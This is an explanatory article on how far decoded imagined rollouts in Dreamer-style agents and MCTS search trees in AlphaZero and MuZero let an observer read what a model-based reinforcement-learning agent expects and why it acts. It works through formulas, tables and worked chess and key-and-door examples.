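# Reading a model-based agent's plans from decoded imagination and search trees

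## What does a model-based agent compute that an observer could read?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent receives an observation from its environment, such as a camera image, and outputs an action, such as a step to the left. The environment then produces a new observation and a reward, a number the designer has defined so that higher is better. Training adjusts the agent to maximize its total reward over time.

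For example, an agent might have to pick up a small key from the floor of a room and carry it to a door. It sees the room through a camera and can step in four directions or pick something up. It earns no reward until the key reaches the door, when it earns 1.

The agent's policy is the function, usually a neural network, that maps its current state to action probabilities. When the agent stands over the key, a good policy puts most of the probability on picking it up. Many agents also compute a value, an estimate of the total future reward from a state. Designers usually discount later rewards, multiplying by a factor slightly below 1 for every step of delay. Murphy (2025) calculates in *Reinforcement Learning* that, with a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is fifteen steps ahead and 0.84 if it is seventeen steps ahead. An agent that takes extra steps on its way to the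 door therefore scores slightly worse.

A model-free agent learns a policy, a value function or both. It takes in the image of the room and outputs numbers for the available actions, but it has no explicit component designed to predict the consequences of those actions, such as what the room will look like a step later. A model-based agent has an explicit model of how the environment responds to actions, which it may use in training, when acting, or both.

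People build model-based agents mainly because these agents need less experience to learn. *Introducing Dreamer* (Hafner, 2020) compared Dreamer, a model-based agent, with D4PG, then the best model-free agent on a benchmark of 20 simulated control tasks. Dreamer averaged 823 points after fewer than 5 million frames, or about 28 hours of simulated time. D4PG averaged 786 after 100 million frames, or 23 days. The comparison didn't measure how easily a person can follow the agent, and whatever an observer can read in such a system is largely a by-product of efforts to make learning more efficient.

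### From camera image to latent state

In these tasks, Dreamer received images of 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 12,288 numbers per image. A network called the encoder compresses each image, together with a memory of what came before, into a latent state, a much smaller vector that summarises what the agent has observed. Because of this memory, the latent state can still carry the key's position after the agent has turned away and the current image no longer shows the key.

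The world model is the learned component that predicts the next latent state, and usually the reward, from a latent state and an action. It can then use the predicted state and another action to predict the state after that. Repeating this without any new observations produces a sequence called an imagined rollout. A decoder turns a latent state back into an image.

One reason an agent might predict in a latent space, which observers can't view directly, instead of predicting the next image is to save computation. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced PlaNet, a predecessor of Dreamer that has to evaluate thousands of action sequences at every time step. PlaNet ranks these sequences by predicted reward, which it computes from the latent state, so it doesn't need to generate an image for each imagined step.

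The other reason is that images are a poor prediction target. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, point out that predicting raw observations far ahead is difficult and does not necessarily lead to good control. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, object that models built to reproduce the pixels use most of their capacity on detail that may be irrelevant. In the room with the key, floor and walls account for nearly all of the 12,288 numbers, but the task depends on the few that belong to the key. A latent state can omit the pattern of the floor without losing anything the agent needs, but an observer could not then draw the whole room from it.

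*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) gives the decoder two purposes, "learning and interpretation", and in Dreamer and PlaNet the agent depends on it for learning. Both train the decoder jointly with the encoder, so if the decoder cannot reconstruct an image, training changes the encoder until the latent state holds more of what was in the image. After training, PlaNet's planner and Dreamer's policy work from latent states and never use decoded frames.

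Decoders are therefore common but optional. *MuDreamer* (2024) describes a variant of Dreamer that learns its world model without reconstructing images. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) added a reconstruction objective to MuZero, which normally has none. The model became slightly more accurate, but the agent's behaviour did not change qualitatively. If an agent has no decoder, an observer can train one afterwards on frozen latent states without altering them.

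Agents usually ignore their own decoded images, but some use them. The policy in IRIS, an agent Murphy describes, takes an image as input, so every imagined rollout has to be decoded into pixels before the policy can respond to it. An observer can therefore see the same frames that the policy uses.

### Training in imagination, or planning before each action

An agent can use its model to update a policy, which Hamrick and colleagues call background planning, or to select the next action, which they call decision-time planning. How the agent uses the model determines what an observer can learn from a displayed prediction.

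Dreamer plans in the background, during training. It starts from latent states of remembered experience and runs the policy and the world model forward together, producing imagined states, actions and rewards. It then adjusts the policy towards the actions that led to more reward. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents the third version, DreamerV3, in which these rollouts are 16 steps long and a value network estimates the reward beyond them. If the door is thirty steps from the key, no training rollout that starts at the key reaches the door, and the delivery counts only as part of the value network's numerical estimate.

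When DreamerV3 acts in the real environment, it samples from its policy network "without lookahead planning". The encoder updates the latent state, and the policy maps that state to action probabilities. An observer who wants to see an imagined future at that moment has to roll the world model forward separately. The newest version, DreamerV4, has a far more powerful world model, a video-generating network trained on 2,500 hours of people playing Minecraft, but according to Murphy, it also uses the model to train a policy in imagination.

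PlaNet has the same type of world model but no policy network, so it chooses actions by comparing imagined futures. At each step it samples a batch of candidate action sequences, predicts the reward each would collect, keeps the best few, samples new candidates around those, and repeats. It then executes the first action of the result and starts over from the new observation. Displaying "the plan" is complicated because the result is the average of a distribution fitted to the best sequences, and that average may not match any single sequence PlaNet imagined.

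Hansen and colleagues use a similar procedure in TD-MPC2. A learned policy suggests some of the candidate sequences, and a value estimate accounts for rewards beyond the planning horizon. Their world model has no decoder to reconstruct camera images. It learns to predict only its own next latent state, the reward and the value. They report that, even without a decoder, the agent outperformed DreamerV3 and a standard model-free agent across 104 control tasks.

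AlphaZero and MuZero also plan before each action, but they use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible action sequences by repeated simulation and spends more simulations on promising branches. AlphaZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi, does not have to learn how the board changes because the rules of the game give the exact next position for every legal move (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). AlphaZero's neural network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.

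MuZero plans without being given the rules, using a learned model that predicts the reward, the value and the policy. Schrittwieser and colleagues state that the model's latent state is not required to contain enough information to reconstruct the observation, or to match the true state of the environment. The nodes of MuZero's tree are therefore vectors with no agreed meaning, unlike the nodes of AlphaZero's tree, which are board positions that any chess player can set up. Both agents choose actions based on visit counts, the numbers of simulations that passed through each branch. MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games.

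| Agent family | What it predicts | Decoder by default? | Search tree? | Does the prediction determine the action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free agents | Action probabilities, values or both | No | No | There is no explicit prediction of consequences |
| Dreamer | Next latent state, reward, image | Yes, jointly trained in the standard versions | No | Not when acting; it shaped the policy in training |
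| IRIS | Next image, by way of a compressed code | Yes, and the policy sees its output | No | Not when acting; it shaped the policy in training |
| PlaNet | Next latent state, reward, image | Yes, jointly trained | No, a set of action sequences | Yes |
| TD-MPC2 | Next latent state, reward, value | No | No, a set of action sequences | Yes |
| AlphaZero | Value and move probabilities; the rules give the next position | None needed | Yes, of real positions | Yes, through visit counts |
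| MuZero | Next latent state, reward, value, policy | No | Yes, of latent states | Yes, through visit counts |

The "yes" in MuZero's row needs a qualification. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) separates the agent's policy prior, which is the raw output of its network, from its behaviour policy, which the search produces. When the two disagree, the agent follows the behaviour policy, but the difference is often small. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that a trained MuZero played Atari well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the network alone. They suggest that the network had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training.

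Hamrick and colleagues measured this more systematically by building variants of MuZero that search only at certain stages. They scored each variant on a scale from 0 percent for a randomly initialised policy to 100 percent for the full agent. One variant used deep search only to compute training targets for its policy and acted directly from the network, without searching. Its median score over eight tasks was 68.5 percent. A minimal variant that looked one step ahead to compute its training targets reached 46.7 percent. They conclude that planning helps most in learning. So even when an agent is designed to search before it acts, much of the benefit of search may already be in the policy's weights, and an observer reading the search tree would not see it there.

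### The transparency claim

A model-based agent could be considered more transparent than a model-free one because it makes an explicit prediction that an observer can display before the agent acts. A model-free policy outputs only action probabilities or values.

The transparency claim is intuitively appealing. Suppose a model-free agent in the room with the key outputs a value of 0.86. That could mean a certain delivery in fifteen steps, or a 90% chance of delivery in five, since 0.9 times the five-step discount of 0.95 is also about 0.86. An observer can't tell from the number whether the agent's estimate has anything to do with the key. A rollout that shows the agent crossing the room, picking up the key and turning to the door seems to settle all of this at a glance. Hafner presents decoded predictions as a way "to gain insights into how the model works". This is more modest than the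 transparency claim, because it concerns the model and not the agent's choice of action.

Judging by the table, the claim seems to combine several properties that do not always occur together. Dreamer has a decoder that produces viewable images, but it does not use a forecast when it acts. TD-MPC2 uses a forecast to choose its actions but cannot show that forecast as an image. PlaNet can do both, but its forecasts are spread over thousands of candidate futures per step. AlphaZero comes closest to what the claim describes, because its move is chosen directly from a search tree of real positions, but it relies on game rules that people wrote in advance. The claim about model-free agents is true of their outputs, but whether they also plan internally is a separate, empirical question.

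### Expectation, reason and outcome

People who ask to see an agent's plan may want to know what the agent expects to happen, why it chose the action, or what will actually happen. These questions need different evidence, though a picture of the agent at the door with the key can seem to answer all three.

We say an agent expects something when its latent states and predictions carry certain information about the future. A readout is anything that presents this information to an observer, such as a frame, a tree or a sentence. It is faithful if it matches the information that the agent's computation contains and uses. Checking this requires comparing the readout with the latent state, because a frame can look plausible without being faithful.

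A displayed rollout is part of the reason for an agent's action only if a different rollout would have led to a different action. Suppose the agent steps left and the rollout shows the key lying to the left. In PlaNet, the rollout is part of the reason by construction, since lower predicted rewards for the leftward sequences would have changed the choice. In Dreamer, an observer could replace the displayed rollout with anything and the agent would still step left, because the policy does not take it as input. When forecasts do cause the action, the agent chooses by comparing them. It went left because left scored higher than right, so displaying only the winning future leaves out half of the explanation.

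An agent's forecast can be wrong because what happens depends on the environment as well as on the agent. Oh uses "trajectory" for a sequence of real interactions and "rollout" for an imagined one. If the agent expects to find the key by the wall, a faithful readout shows that expectation even if the key is no longer there. A forecast can be wrong even when the agent has a perfect model. AlphaZero knows exactly how every move changes the board, but it has to use its own policy to predict the opponent's replies, and a real opponent may play something else.

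## How is an imagined rollout turned into frames, and what do the frames show?

An observer can see what a Dreamer agent predicts by running its world model forward from the present and decoding the resulting latent states into the frames of a short video. The agent already has all the components needed for this, because training requires them.

### The parts of the world model

Dreamer's world model is a recurrent state-space model, a design introduced in PlaNet. It splits the latent state into a deterministic part, $h_t$, which carries the memory of earlier steps, and a random part, $z_t$, which is sampled from a probability distribution and covers what the agent cannot know for sure. Hafner and colleagues gave PlaNet the deterministic part because purely random transitions make it hard to retain information over several steps. The random part mattered even more, since PlaNet did not learn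 without it.

Hafner and colleagues list six components for DreamerV3. In the formulas, $x_t$ is the image at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, $\sim$ means "sampled from", and a hat marks a prediction.

| Component | Formula | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$ | Updates the memory after an action |
| Encoder | $z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$ | Samples the random part with the current image |
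| Dynamics predictor | $\hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$ | Samples the random part without the image |
| Reward predictor | $\hat r_t \sim p(\hat r_t \mid h_t, z_t)$ | Predicts the reward |
| Continue predictor | $\hat c_t \sim p(\hat c_t \mid h_t, z_t)$ | Predicts whether the episode goes on (1) or ends (0) |
| Decoder | $\hat x_t \sim p(\hat x_t \mid h_t, z_t)$ | Draws the image |

The encoder and the dynamics predictor produce the same part of the latent state from different information. Suppose the agent turns to face a corner it has never looked at. The dynamics predictor receives only the memory, so it can only assign a probability, say 30%, to the key lying there. The encoder also receives the camera image, which removes most of that uncertainty if the key is in view. A frame decoded from the encoder's state is a reconstruction of the current camera image, while a frame decoded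 from the predictor's state is a forecast. Both can look equally sharp, so a film that combines them needs a label showing where the forecast begins.

Training brings the two distributions together with a dynamics loss and a representation loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \max\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[\mathrm{sg}(q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)) \,\Vert\, p(z_t \mid h_t)]\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \max\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \,\Vert\, \mathrm{sg}(p(z_t \mid h_t))]\big)$$

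KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and sg ("stop gradient") marks the side that the loss leaves unchanged. The dynamics loss moves the predictor towards the encoder. The representation loss, with a tenth of the weight, moves the encoder towards what the predictor can predict. This pressure on the encoder is one way a small object might drop out of the latent state, and Hafner and colleagues note that games in which single pixels matter need the pressure to be weak. Both losses stop having an effect once the divergence falls below 1 nat, or about 1.44 bits.

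During training, the decoder only receives latent states that the encoder computed using a real image. When it decodes an imagined rollout, it receives predicted states instead. Training it on predictions many steps ahead would reduce this mismatch, but according to Hafner and colleagues, that typically takes too much computation for images. The decoded frames are therefore reliable only as long as the predicted states resemble those the decoder was trained on.

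### Making the film

1. The observer feeds the agent a few real images and the actions taken between them. The sequence model and the encoder turn these into a latent state.
2. The policy maps the latent state to action probabilities, and the observer samples one action.
3. The sequence model computes the next $h$ from the latent state and the action, and the dynamics predictor samples the next $\hat z$. No new image enters.
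4. The decoder draws a frame from the predicted state. Beside it the observer prints the predicted reward, the probability that the episode continues, and the value.
5. The observer repeats steps 2 to 4 from the predicted state.

Step 3 never uses the frame, so a badly drawn frame doesn't disturb the rest of the rollout.

The printed numbers help in reading the frames. DreamerV3 uses a discount factor of 0.997, so if the agent holds the key ten steps from the door, the value should start near 0.97 and rise towards 1, while the predicted reward stays at 0 until the delivery. If the value drops suddenly between two frames that look alike, the latent state may contain something the decoder doesn't reconstruct, or the value network may be wrong.

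An observer can also print the full distribution over returns (total discounted rewards) that DreamerV3's value network outputs, rather than only its mean, which is the value. Ideally, the distribution would distinguish a late but certain delivery, which gives a single peak, from a quick but uncertain delivery with the same value, which adds a second peak at zero. In practice, the difference may be less clear because the value network learns from estimates that already contain averages.

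### Why one film is not enough

The action in step 2 and the latent state in step 3 are both random draws, so running the procedure twice from the same moment can produce two different futures. If the dynamics predictor gives the key a 30% chance of being in the unseen corner, about three films in ten should show it there and the rest should show bare floor, though each film looks equally definite. If an outcome has a 10% probability, a single film will miss it nine times in ten, and it takes 29 films to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

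This applies even when the environment is deterministic. Hafner and colleagues point out that a task can be stochastic from the agent's perspective because the agent cannot see everything at the start. PlaNet sampled only one rollout for each candidate action sequence because it was comparing a thousand sequences at a time, and its designers preferred to use the computation on more sequences. An observer who wants to know what might follow from one action doesn't have that reason to sample only one rollout.

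The share of decoded rollouts in which something happens reflects the model's probability of that event, which may differ from the true one. DreamerV3 also mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into the dynamics predictor's output to keep it from becoming completely certain, so an occasional strange rollout may mean very little.

### Recorded actions and the policy's own actions

The best-known films in the Dreamer papers leave out step 2. For *Dream to Control* (2019), the first Dreamer paper, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues encoded the first five images of two held-out recordings and predicted the next 45 steps "given only the actions". In the DreamerV3 paper, the model also receives five images and the full action sequence, and it predicts 45 frames of a maze, a four-legged robot or Minecraft without seeing any more images. For PlaNet, the team replayed randomly selected action sequences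 from test episodes, in which the agent had acted with added noise.

Recorded actions come with recorded images, so a reader can compare the prediction with what really happened. The comparison tests whether the model can predict what follows from given actions, but it does not show what the current policy would do. Suppose an early version of the agent once walked past the key. Given those actions, a perfect world model will produce a film of the agent walking past the key, even if the current policy would pick it up. Such films are also limited evidence of accuracy, because there are only a handful of them and readers judge them by eye.

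To see the policy's own choices, the observer has to restore step 2. Dreamer generates its training rollouts this way, as *MuDreamer* describes. However, the observer then has no recording to check the decoded frames against, unless the agent goes on to take exactly the same actions.

When the policy chooses the actions in a film, those actions also depend on the model's predictions. The second action responds to a predicted state, whereas in the real room the agent looks again after its first step and responds to what it sees. If the key is not where the model predicted, the rest of the film no longer applies. Even the first action in the film can differ from the one the agent takes, because the policy samples its actions. To see what the agent expects from the step it has just chosen, an observer can fix the film's first action to that step.

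### The agent acts without the film

Even if a film shows the agent stepping left to the key and the real agent then steps left, the film is not the reason, because Dreamer's policy does not take a rollout as input. When DreamerV3 acts, it computes three things:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(a_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy. Part of the world model is at work here, but only to keep the latent state up to date. An observer could delete the dynamics predictor, the reward and continue predictors, the decoder and the value network from a trained agent, and its action probabilities would stay exactly the same. Yet these are the parts that turn a latent state into a film with numbers beside it. The film is a forecast that the observer makes with the agent's own parts, and it isn't a step in the agent's decision.

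Imagined rollouts used in training are at least an indirect cause of the agent's actions, because the policy learned from them. In the first Dreamer, training traced the predicted value back through the imagined states to calculate how the policy's actions should change. DreamerV3 makes an imagined action more likely if the return that followed it was higher than the value network's estimate.

But the film an observer makes today shows a new rollout, not one of those used in training. Each update also combines many rollouts. DreamerV3 draws 16 recorded sequences of 64 steps at a time, which would give 1,024 rollouts if one starts at every step. The world model and the policy also keep changing during training, so the current model may predict something different from the rollouts that trained the policy to turn left. If the film shows the agent walking into a wall, the error may be entirely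 in the world model, and turning left may still be the right move.

### Fifteen steps and one number

DreamerV3 acts 20 times per second in Minecraft, so a 16-step training rollout (15 steps according to the paper's table of settings) covers 0.8 seconds. By comparison, an experienced human player needs about 20 minutes to find a diamond.

Extending an imagined rollout to get more frames is easy. The 45 predicted frames in the papers cover almost three times as many steps as the training rollouts. In Minecraft that is only 2.25 seconds, and the policy was never trained on states predicted that far ahead.

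Everything after the end of a training rollout enters through the value network. The training target for the state at step $t$ is

$$R_t^\lambda = r_t + \gamma c_t\,[\lambda R_{t+1}^\lambda + (1-\lambda)\, v_t]$$

where $r_t$ is the predicted reward, $c_t$ is the continue flag, $v_t$ is the value and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The constant $\lambda$, which is 0.95, sets how far the target relies on the rest of the rollout instead of the value network's estimate. At the last step, $T$, the target is simply $v_T$, and this single number stands in for the whole remainder of the episode.

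That remainder can make up most of the agent's discounted return. With a discount factor of 0.997, an agent that earns the same reward at every step of a very long episode gets about 95% of its discounted return after the sixteenth step.

Hafner and colleagues compared the first Dreamer with PlaNet and with a version of Dreamer that had no value network, using rollouts of different lengths. The value network made performance much less dependent on rollout length and allowed the agent to solve long tasks. Dreamer's ability to account for rewards beyond the rollout comes largely from its value predictions, which cannot be decoded into frames.

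### When imagined outcomes select the action

PlaNet uses imagined outcomes to choose its actions. Each round of its search samples 1,000 sequences of 12 actions and keeps the best 100. It runs ten rounds per decision, so it imagines 10,000 rollouts before choosing each action.

Hafner and colleagues also tried a simpler planner that samples 1,000 action sequences once and takes the first action of the best one. This would be much more convenient for an observer, because the planner selects a single rollout that could be shown as a film, but it did worse on all six tasks. Both planners compare predicted rewards, not frames.

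A more recent system, *DREAMSTEER* (Cui, Arnaud and colleagues, 2026), uses the frames themselves. It adds imagined outcomes to an existing robot policy called π0, a vision-language-action model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. DREAMSTEER combines π0 with a world model and a scoring network, each trained separately, so it is not a Dreamer agent. All three stay frozen, and the team used no data from the test environment to train them.

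The policy first proposes five candidate movements, each a sequence of ten actions. The system adds eight simple fixed movements, such as moving the gripper left or closing it. The world model predicts the outcome of all 13 candidates in a latent space, and a decoder turns the predictions into images. The scoring network then looks at each pair of successive images and estimates how much progress the robot has made towards the instruction. The score of candidate $k$ is

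$$S^{(k)} = \sum_{j=1}^{10} V\big(\hat o^{(k)}_{t+j-1},\, \hat o^{(k)}_{t+j},\, \ell\big)$$

where $V$ is the scoring network, $\hat o^{(k)}$ are the decoded images, starting from the current real one, and $\ell$ is the instruction. The robot executes the candidate with the highest score. (A supplementary passage describes the decoder as a visualization aid, which is hard to square with this formula.)

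Cui and colleagues tested the system on a real robot arm, which made 20 attempts to pick up each of four unfamiliar objects and put it in a container.

| How the robot chose its movement | Successes in 80 attempts |
|---|---|
| One sample from π0 | 19 (23.75%) |
| Highest score among π0 samples | 34 (42.5%) |
| Highest score among π0 samples and fixed movements | 53 (66.25%) |
| Random choice among π0 samples and fixed movements | 0 |
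| Highest score among fixed movements only | 0 |

Random choice among the same candidates the full system used never succeeded, so scoring the imagined outcomes clearly affected what the robot did. But random choice is a weak baseline, because most of the candidates were fixed movements that cannot complete the task by themselves. Comparing one π0 sample with the best of several is fairer. The gain in that comparison was smaller, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly.

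In a separate test with several objects on the table, the robot touched or tried to grasp the object named in the instruction in 45 of 80 attempts, compared with 31 for π0 alone.

Unlike Dreamer's frames, DREAMSTEER's frames can affect what the robot does, because different frames would receive different scores. An observer sees the same images that the scoring network receives. Those images can mislead the observer and produce wrong scores. The team describes cases in which different outcomes looked alike from the single camera and the system scored a worse one higher. Scores for imagined clips also correlated only moderately with scores for real clips (0.66).

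To understand the choice, an observer would need all 13 films and their scores, not just the winning film, and would still have to work out why the scoring network, another large neural network, rated one film above another. The method is also slow for now, at about 13 seconds per decision, although the candidates could run in parallel.

### How Dreamer 4 produces and displays its frames

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4 (also written DreamerV4), which replaces the recurrent state-space model with a much larger video model. An encoder and a decoder first learn together to compress and redraw game video, and are then frozen. A second network, a transformer, learns to predict the compressed next frame from earlier frames and actions.

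To generate a frame, the transformer starts from random noise and refines it in four passes. The decoder then draws the result at 640 by 360 pixels, whereas DreamerV3 used 64 by 64 images. Different starting noise can lead to a different future, so here too a single video shows only one possible future. Because the compression is fixed before the agent learns any task, rewards don't affect which details it keeps.

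The paper's opening figure shows decoded rollouts from training, in which the policy chose the actions. Unlike the replayed recordings in the earlier papers, these rollouts show how the policy behaves in imagination. Training also assigns a predicted reward and a value to every step, and an observer would want to see both beside each frame.

Two design choices make such films more informative. The world model has no direct access to the agent's task, so it cannot predict success merely because the agent was given that task. Hafner and colleagues also trained its predictions on a uniform sample of the recordings, without the extra selection of successful sequences used to train the policy. They wanted to avoid "optimistic generations", because a world model trained mostly on successful sequences might show the agent succeeding whatever it did.

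A viewer could still overestimate how much long-range planning the films show. When Dreamer 4 looks for diamonds, it follows a list of subtasks that people wrote: collect logs, make planks, build a crafting table, and so on up to the diamond. The value refers to the current subtask, so if it rises while a film shows the agent chopping a tree, the rise reflects an expectation about logs. The long-range plan from the tree to the diamond comes from the list.

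The paper also shows films in which a human player chose the actions with a mouse and keyboard. The player attempted 16 tasks inside the world model, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. Like replaying recordings, this tests the world model rather than the policy, but it is a harder test because the player can try things that no recording contains.

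The model's context reaches back only 9.6 seconds, and inventory items are sometimes unclear or change over time. These items take up little of the screen, but they determine what the agent can build or mine next.

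## What does a search tree show about the outcomes an agent expects?

A decoded video shows one possible future at a time, and Dreamer doesn't use it to choose actions. AlphaZero, by contrast, builds a tree of possible futures before every move and uses the numbers in that tree to choose the move. The tree's nodes are ordinary board positions, so an observer can read them without a decoder. It is harder to tell which of the many positions the agent expects to reach, and how much evidence supports each.

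### How AlphaZero grows its tree

AlphaZero's search relies on one neural network, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues trained entirely on games that AlphaZero played against itself (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). The network gives each move a probability, called the prior.

The root of the tree is the current position, and every branch is a legal move. For each branch the search stores the prior $P$, the visit count $N$ and the mean value $Q$, which is the average of all the evaluations that came back through that branch. One simulation has four steps:

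1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the search follows the branch with the highest selection score at each node until it leaves the tree.
2. **Expansion.** It adds the position it has reached to the tree.
3. **Evaluation.** The network outputs a value for the new position and priors for the moves available there. Older MCTS programs played semi-random moves to the end of the game at this point. AlphaZero uses the network's estimate, unless the game is already over and the rules give the result.
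4. **Backup.** The search carries the value back along the path to the root, adding 1 to each visit count and updating each mean.

In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move and then chose a move at random, with probability proportional to its visit count. In matches, it played the most-visited move. Choosing the move with the highest mean value instead would be risky, because the mean for a move visited only once can come from a single overoptimistic evaluation.

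The selection score in step 1 decides where the simulations go. *Chess AI* (2021) gives the formula. In simplified notation, the score of a move $a$ is

$$Q(a) + U(a), \qquad U(a) = C\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+N(a)}$$

where $n$ is the total number of visits to all the moves from the same position. The factor $C$ rises slowly with $n$:

$$C = c_{\text{init}} + \ln\left(1 + \frac{n+1}{c_{\text{base}}}\right)$$

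$Q$ favours moves that have turned out well so far. $U$ is an exploration bonus. It is large for a move with a high prior, shrinks each time the search visits that move, and grows slowly while the search visits others. The university lecture slides *NPFL122, Lecture 10* (ÚFAL, 2021) list AlphaZero's constants as $c_{\text{init}} = 1.25$ and $c_{\text{base}} = 19{,}652$, and remark that the AlphaZero paper offers no experiments to support them.

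### A tree with three moves

Suppose AlphaZero has run 100 simulations across a knight move, a pawn move and a queen sacrifice. Values here are expected scores, with 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. $C$ is 1.255 and the square root of 100 is 10, so the bonus for the knight move is $1.255 \times 0.5 \times 10 / 61 = 0.103$.

| Move | Prior | Visits | Mean value | Bonus | Selection score |
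|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight move | 0.5 | 60 | 0.55 | 0.103 | 0.653 |
| Pawn move | 0.3 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.121 | 0.621 |
| Queen sacrifice | 0.2 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.228 | 0.428 |

The next simulation goes through the knight move. The queen sacrifice has the largest bonus, but the bonus isn't large enough to make up for its low mean. If the knight move's mean stays at 0.55, the search will visit it 22 more times before returning to the pawn move. With $c_{\text{init}}$ set to 2.5 instead of 1.25, the search would return after four more visits. So visit counts depend partly on a setting the designers picked, and an observer can't compare counts between two programs without knowing that setting.

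If the search stopped now, AlphaZero would play the knight move in a match, with an expected score of about 0.55. The pawn move is a serious alternative. Its share of the visits equals its prior, and its mean value is only 0.05 lower, a gap that more simulations might close or reverse. The search raised the knight move from a prior of 50% to 60% of the visits and lowered the queen sacrifice from 20% to 10%.

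The queen sacrifice's mean value of 0.20 comes from only ten visits, so it is weak evidence about the move. Each simulation adds at most one position, so this branch contains at most ten positions, while the opponent may have thirty or so legal replies to the sacrifice alone. The mean could come from ten evaluations near 0.20, or from two near-certain wins and eight near-certain losses. An observer can conclude that the early evaluations were poor and the search shifted to other moves, but cannot conclude from this branch that the sacrifice loses or reliably predict how the game would continue.

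An observer has to check a value's scale before interpreting it. Silver and colleagues score a loss as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1, and on that scale the knight move's 0.55 would be 0.10. An observer can't tell from either number how many of the expected points come from draws.

### The principal line and the moves the agent rejected

To find the principal line, an observer starts at the root and follows the most-visited branch from each node. Of the 60 simulations through the knight move, one ended at the resulting position and the other 59 continued into the opponent's replies. If 41 of those went into a capture, 14 into a retreat and 4 into a check, the capture is the reply that AlphaZero expects. If the most-visited branches after the capture have 25, 11 and 4 visits, the principal line is five moves long, but only four simulations reached the last move, which may be little more than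 the network's first guess. It therefore helps to print the visit count beside every move.

The values of the replies have to be converted from the opponent's perspective to the agent's, because the players want opposite outcomes. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) multiplies the value by −1 after every turn. On a scale from 0 to 1, the equivalent is to subtract it from 1, so a capture worth 0.47 to the opponent is worth 0.53 to the agent. The capture's 41 visits out of 59 reflect what AlphaZero would do in the opponent's place, so they don't mean that a human opponent has a 69% chance of playing it.

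The principal line often makes little sense without the alternatives. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a chess position in which AlphaZero, playing White, moves a bishop to g5, then retreats it to e3 after Black attacks it by advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop could have gone directly to e3, as a grandmaster suggested, so the line on its own seems to show AlphaZero wasting a move.

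The tree also contains the direct move to e3. In that line, Black exchanges a pair of knights, brings the other knight to h5 and then pushes a pawn to f5. After comparing the two lines, the grandmaster noted that the push to f5 is much weaker once Black has a pawn on h6, where it also gives White a target to attack. The detour was worth making because it led Black to put a pawn there. The tree contains only moves and numbers, so this explanation had to come from the grandmaster, and a weaker player might have missed it when comparing the same branches.

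### Misreadings

A search tree contains many futures that the agent doesn't expect. The exploration bonus sends simulations down branches that the search has rarely visited, and in training Silver and colleagues also added random noise to the priors at the root. If an observer finds a branch in which AlphaZero loses its queen for nothing, it is usually there because the search tried the move and rejected it.

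A mean can also hide a losing reply. Suppose that 57 of the 60 simulations through the knight move returned about 0.58, and that the other three found a reply that checkmates AlphaZero. The mean is still 0.55. An opponent who sees the checkmate will play it every time, so the mean is misleading here, though it could fairly summarize a small risk if the outcomes depended on dice. Minimax search, the traditional method in chess programs, assumes the best reply at every turn, so it would give the knight move a value of 0. With more simulations, AlphaZero's search should shift towards the dangerous reply and pull the mean down, but a search that stops early leaves the mean too high.

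Silver and colleagues averaged the neural network's evaluations because its errors tend to cancel out in an average, whereas minimax passes the largest error straight to the root. But a selective tree can miss a crucial move. Qian, Miller and Zhao (2025) tried to fix this weakness in *Exploring Explainable Multi-agent MCTS-minimax Hybrids in Board Game Using Process Mining* by adding short minimax searches to MCTS.

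An observer can trace the 0.55 back to the values of the positions at the tips of the branches, but a neural network produced those values, and the tree doesn't show how. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted from the network's internal activations. This is encouraging, though a network may represent a concept without using it to evaluate a position.

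### Making large trees readable

AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second at tournament speed, or about 4.8 million for a one-minute move. Nobody can read a tree that large node by node, so researchers have tried to generate summaries of its important parts.

One approach is to collect better statistics during the search. MCTS programs often include enhancements that improve play without knowledge of the specific game. In *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025) use the data from these enhancements to write explanations. They built their agent in Ludii, a system with more than 1,400 games. A set of rules selects the most informative facts, and templates turn them into sentences.

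An enhancement called score bounds addresses the problem with mean scores by tracking the best and worst results still possible in each branch. When the two coincide, the branch is solved. In one example from the board game Breakthrough, the chosen move had a mean score of 0.46 on a scale from −1 to +1, equivalent to winning about 73% of the time. An observer who saw only the mean would have thought a win was likely, but the bounds proved that the move forced a win in two turns.

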